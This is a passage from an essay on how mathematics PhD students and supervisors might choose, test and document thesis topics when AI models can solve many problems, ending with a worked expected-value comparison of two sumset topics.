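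In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University of China proposes a strict rule for assigning credit, which is to subtract everything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would remain for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Under this rule, the main ideas of the spanning-tree paper would count for nothing as human work, and the simplification would count only if a model couldn't have done it. Etingof and Gerovitch take almost the opposite view, valuing a theorem equally with or without heavy AI help and then judging the mathematician through conversation. A student can't know which standard a hiring committee will use in 2032, but work that the student chose, understands completely and can explain without notes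 does fairly well under both.

A student who spends a year simplifying a famous proof may well finish too late, since researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. Less famous results are probably a safer choice, because far fewer experts are reading them. Simplifying can also mean looking for a different proof. On the night of the October release, Moshkovitz texted Aaronson that there may still be a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture based on the half-space code. She finds that code natural, unlike the strange one the model invented. A second proof would be new mathematics even though the theorem is already known to be true.

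Most of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey don't want to do only this kind of work, simplifying existing proofs. But it has advantages as a first project. The student knows that the theorem is true, starts from a complete argument, and can measure progress by how much shorter or clearer the proof gets.

### Theories, and the risk of having only one use for them

Some mathematicians used to count 1 as a prime number. But if 1 is prime, then 6 can be written as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and the rule that every number breaks up into primes in exactly one way fails. Both definitions are consistent, so no proof could have decided between them. Mathematicians chose to leave 1 out because that made the rest of the theory simpler.

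Work like this is hard to scoop because nobody has a stated question to give to a model. It also fits several predictions about the future of mathematics. In the same texts, Moshkovitz imagined a mathematical world that is "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and carry out. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics, and argues that human understanding can still deepen even as producing results depends less on it. These are hopes from people with good judgement, and there is no evidence yet on whether a theory-building thesis helps a student more than a problem-solving one.

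A theory can also lose its purpose. Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley started, directly targeted one question about permanents and determinants. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d you can turn the permanent into a determinant by changing a sign:

permanent of (a, b / c, d) = ad + bc = determinant of (a, −b / c, d)

The smallest determinant that can express the permanent of a three-row matrix has seven rows. For n rows, the best known construction needs 2^n − 1, which is more than a million when n is 20. Mulmuley's programme uses deep algebra and geometry to try to show that the size has to grow faster than any fixed power of n. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP imply this, and Aaronson reports that neither uses the programme's methods. People who valued the programme only as a route to that theorem lost most of their reason for working on it in one day, but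 those who were also using it to study the symmetries of polynomials can continue that research.

The practical test for a student's theory is therefore whether it has at least two independent uses. A first-year student can seldom judge that alone, so the supervisor has to provide the research programme and some of the taste. The student also needs small results along the way, because a definition may take ten years to prove useful, which is too long for a thesis.

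### Problems that start outside mathematics

Practical problems, such as deciding which nurse works which shift, often require making a long list of choices as well as possible. Writing down the costs and the rules turns them into optimisation problems. *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (Rybin, 2026) covers ten such problems from a public collection, for which nine years of work on commercial software hadn't found the best answer or proved that it was the best. A single agent usually needed half an hour per problem, and Rybin found that it outperformed all the software people had designed.

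Each prompt in these experiments came with a file that gave the full objective and constraints. One of Rybin's own tests shows how much the result depends on that file. He asked Astra to minimize a small image-recognition program's error on its training pictures, without describing the task as training a program. Astra did well on this objective, and the program classified every training picture correctly. But it classified only about 70% of new pictures correctly, compared with 85% for ordinary training. The prompt gave the wrong objective, and only someone who knew what the program was for would have noticed.

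A student who works with a hospital, a laboratory or a power company learns which constraints matter by asking the people involved and watching the model's best answer fail in practice. If someone publishes a better algorithm, the student can use it and still has the data, the partner's trust and that knowledge. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect opportunities to apply mathematics to expand greatly, and mention AI safety as a promising area for jobs. The drawbacks are that partners lose interest, data arrive late, and a pure mathematics department may not regard the result as mathematics, so the student should ask the department about this before starting.

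### Testing the problem, and keeping a record

The most detailed published advice on setting up a doctorate comes from a group of researchers in symplectic geometry. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) warns that AI may quickly solve the problems supervisors propose, so it advises them to test a problem on AI just as they would check it against the recent literature.

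One failed attempt isn't much of a test, as Conitzer's experience showed. Suppose half of a supervisor's candidate problems are within a model's reach, and that it solves those seven times in ten. After one failure, there is still a 23% chance that the problem is within reach:

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.23

After three failures the chance would be under 3% if the attempts were independent. It is usually higher, because a model may go wrong in the same way each time. Three attempts would cost about $11 at October's prices, and it makes sense to repeat them whenever a better model comes out.

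Running the test on a commercial product makes a private question less private. The geometers warn students not to give a commercial model a collaborator's unpublished results without permission. Models that run on a department's own computers avoid the problem, but October's blind test suggests that they are much weaker, so passing the test on one of them means less. Supervisors will have to weigh this themselves, because nobody has measured how often a private question leaks.

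The geometers want students to record any prompt that produced mathematical content, along with the answer, in something like a laboratory notebook. Students should declare this use in the thesis and in papers, and agree with the supervisor from the start on how to document it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* has a short declaration naming the models that helped with the writing, and Lean files for its results have also been published. Guo prefers to say what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, rather than advertise a particular product, but a notebook can record both the product and what it did.

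Under the geometers' rules, besides disclosing their use of AI, students must fully master every result obtained with it, check every step and take sole responsibility for mistakes. AI-generated text can't count as a thesis manuscript, and AI is never a co-author. The defence, the oral examination at the end of a PhD, should be long enough to establish that the student has mastered all the new results. The examiners should also assess the student's own contribution and creativity, and tell the student in advance what they expect. Such a defence would have been a good idea before AI too, but it matters more now because a thesis by itself is weaker evidence of what its author can do.

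The geometers want institutions to pay for AI tools, so that students' progress doesn't depend on whether they can afford a subscription. They also worry about students becoming isolated as they work one-on-one with a chatbot, so they recommend regular, deep discussions with supervisors and early contact with other researchers. They expect thesis topics to become more open-ended and students to need more independence and breadth. That may be hard on students who would have done well with a clear question and a few years to answer it.

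Nobody has tested these rules, and the geometers accept that the rules may soon be obsolete. Supervisors still have to base their decisions on something. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, the theoretical computer scientist Clément Canonne (2026) asks senior academics to behave like parents in a crisis, who work out a plan even when they aren't in control. Canonne calls this a duty of care. One cheap way to meet it would be a written promise at the start that, if AI solves the student's problem, the supervisor will help find another and the department will extend the funding by an agreed number of months.

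### A thesis that need not be first

Etingof and Gerovitch propose that a thesis shouldn't have to contain the first proof of anything. Its originality could lie in ideas, methods, questions, connections or a synthesis of what others have done. If departments accepted this, being scooped would harm a student much less, and a student could earn a doctorate just by explaining an AI proof.

The obstacle is that a doctorate has to be recognized outside the department that grants it. If one department accepted such theses while hiring committees elsewhere still looked for new theorems, its students would be at a disadvantage when applying for jobs. Etingof and Gerovitch want a change to hiring by conversation, which would help, but no single department can bring it about. A student whose supervisor likes the idea should still ask who will read the thesis afterwards and what they will be looking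 for.

They also want students to specialise later and to spend more time in seminars, reading groups and advanced courses. Breadth has become more useful because models draw on many fields at once, and a student who knows only one can't judge much of what they produce. Aougab similarly advises dividing time between the fundamentals and whatever may become the new fundamentals. Aougab never needed to solve a differential equation exactly in research but found the practice helpful, and courses still teach integrals even though computer algebra systems can compute them. But breadth takes time, and an American student with nearly six years can fit in an extra year of courses more easily than a European student with three or four.

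Their most concrete proposal is a small research group that shares its use of AI. It works in this order:

1. The members meet and think about a problem together, and the students take notes.
2. The member of faculty who leads the group gives the notes to an AI system and asks for a response.
3. Different students study and check different parts of the response, and the group discusses them.
4. The group writes up its ideas in a shared document and keeps revising it, with comments from students, faculty and AI.

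People do their thinking before they see the AI's output, which resembles the arrangement that did no measurable harm in the Turkish school experiment. They also share a task that would otherwise be lonely. However, nobody has reported results from such a group, and it might not suit a student who needs individual credit, because a committee will still want to know who did what if the group proves something important.

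### Working without AI

Some mathematicians don't use AI and don't intend to start. Etingof and Gerovitch call them "AI-vegan mathematicians", a phrase that came up again at an MIT panel in November, according to *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026). Andrew Ng, a PhD student at Bonn, refuses to use AI because of the conduct of the companies that make the models and the environmental cost, including the water and electricity that data centres use and the people and wildlife they displace. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) also wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who tries to understand how people understand mathematics. Others refuse because they enjoy the slow work or think it is how they learn.

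None of these reasons depends on AI being bad at mathematics, so the results of 2026 don't refute them. A student who gets an idea after three weeks alone with a problem has had the full training, even if a model could have solved the problem in that time. But working this way takes longer. Colleagues who use AI will search the literature faster, find their mistakes sooner and probably publish more, and the student is at least as likely as they are to be scooped.

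The geometers ask supervisors to support each student's choice about using AI, without forbidding or requiring it. They also tell students that whatever they think of AI, "ignoring AI is not an option." These positions are compatible if a student can know what AI does without using it. For example, the supervisor could try the proposed problem on an AI and report only whether the AI solved it. A student who objects to AI on environmental grounds may not want even that, so student and supervisor should settle the question at the start.

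In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford objects to a stronger version of the refusal. He argues that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not preserve unsolved problems "merely to protect a familiar way of working." This is a good argument against asking others not to solve problems, but it doesn't apply to someone who works alone on a problem, knowing that somebody may solve it first. Projects where being first matters least, such as a new account of a known theory, suit this person best. Etingof and Gerovitch's looser definition of a thesis would therefore help students who avoid AI as much as those who rely on it.

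### One choice at three speeds

Suppose a first-year student in Europe started in autumn 2026 and has three years for research, beginning in January 2027. The student's field is sumsets, and the supervisor has suggested two topics.

Topic A is to lower the exponent in the bound on N(h, k) that ChatGPT proved for Gowers. For sums of four numbers, the student might hope to lower the exponent from 640 to below 100. The question is precise and public, so the student's first job is to check whether anyone has answered it since the summer.

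Topic B starts from the trick that proof uses to replace geometric series. The student would rewrite the proof clearly, collect other constructions that use geometric series, and look for a general rule about when the replacement works. No list of open problems contains this question, and it may not have a good answer.

Suppose a thesis on A is worth 10 points if it succeeds, and 3 if the student fails or someone else solves A first. A thesis on B is worth 8 if the student finds a general rule, and 4 if the result is only a clear account with several worked cases. If nobody else solves A within three years, the student has a 70% chance of solving it. The chance of finding a general rule for B is one in three, or one in five if AI progress is rapid. All of these numbers are guesses, as are the yearly chances below that someone else solves A.

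| Plan | Slow progress (10% a year) | Steady progress (25%) | Rapid progress (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for three years | 6.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| B for three years | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| A, with a review after a year | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

For example, under steady progress A has a 42% chance of staying unsolved for three years, so the student solves it first 30% of the time, and the expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3, or about 5.1. In the bottom row, the student moves to B after one year if somebody has solved A or if progress has been rapid. Starting B late halves the chance of success to one in ten under rapid progress, and cuts it to one in five otherwise.

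If the three speeds are equally likely, A averages 5.0 points and B averages 5.2, a difference too small to matter when the scores are guesses. A with a review averages 5.6, so in this example fixing a date for changing course matters more than choosing the right topic. With other odds, the topic can matter more. A student who is sure that progress won't be slow should start with B if the chance of rapid progress is above about one in three.

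The comparison depends most on the 3, the value of a thesis on A if someone else proves the result first. If the department accepted a good account of the attempt and of the rival proof, raising that value to 5, A would be better than B at all three speeds of AI progress, even without a review. The student can't control how fast AI improves, but the supervisor and the department decide much of what such a thesis is worth.

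Both topics begin with the same three months of work on Rajagopal's paper and ChatGPT's proof, so the student needn't choose between them until April. Meanwhile, the supervisor should write down ten published questions that seem about as hard as A and put them away until the review on 17 January 2028. If about one has an answer by then, progress has been slow. Two or three would mean steady progress, and six would mean rapid progress. Four would be ambiguous, since the sample is small.

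On the same day, the supervisor gives A to the best public model three times, and the student explains ChatGPT's proof at a blackboard without notes. If any of the three attempts brings the exponent below 100, or six of the ten questions have been solved, the student moves to B and takes everything learned about the proof. The student and supervisor should write this rule down in advance, because after a year's work both will want to continue with A.
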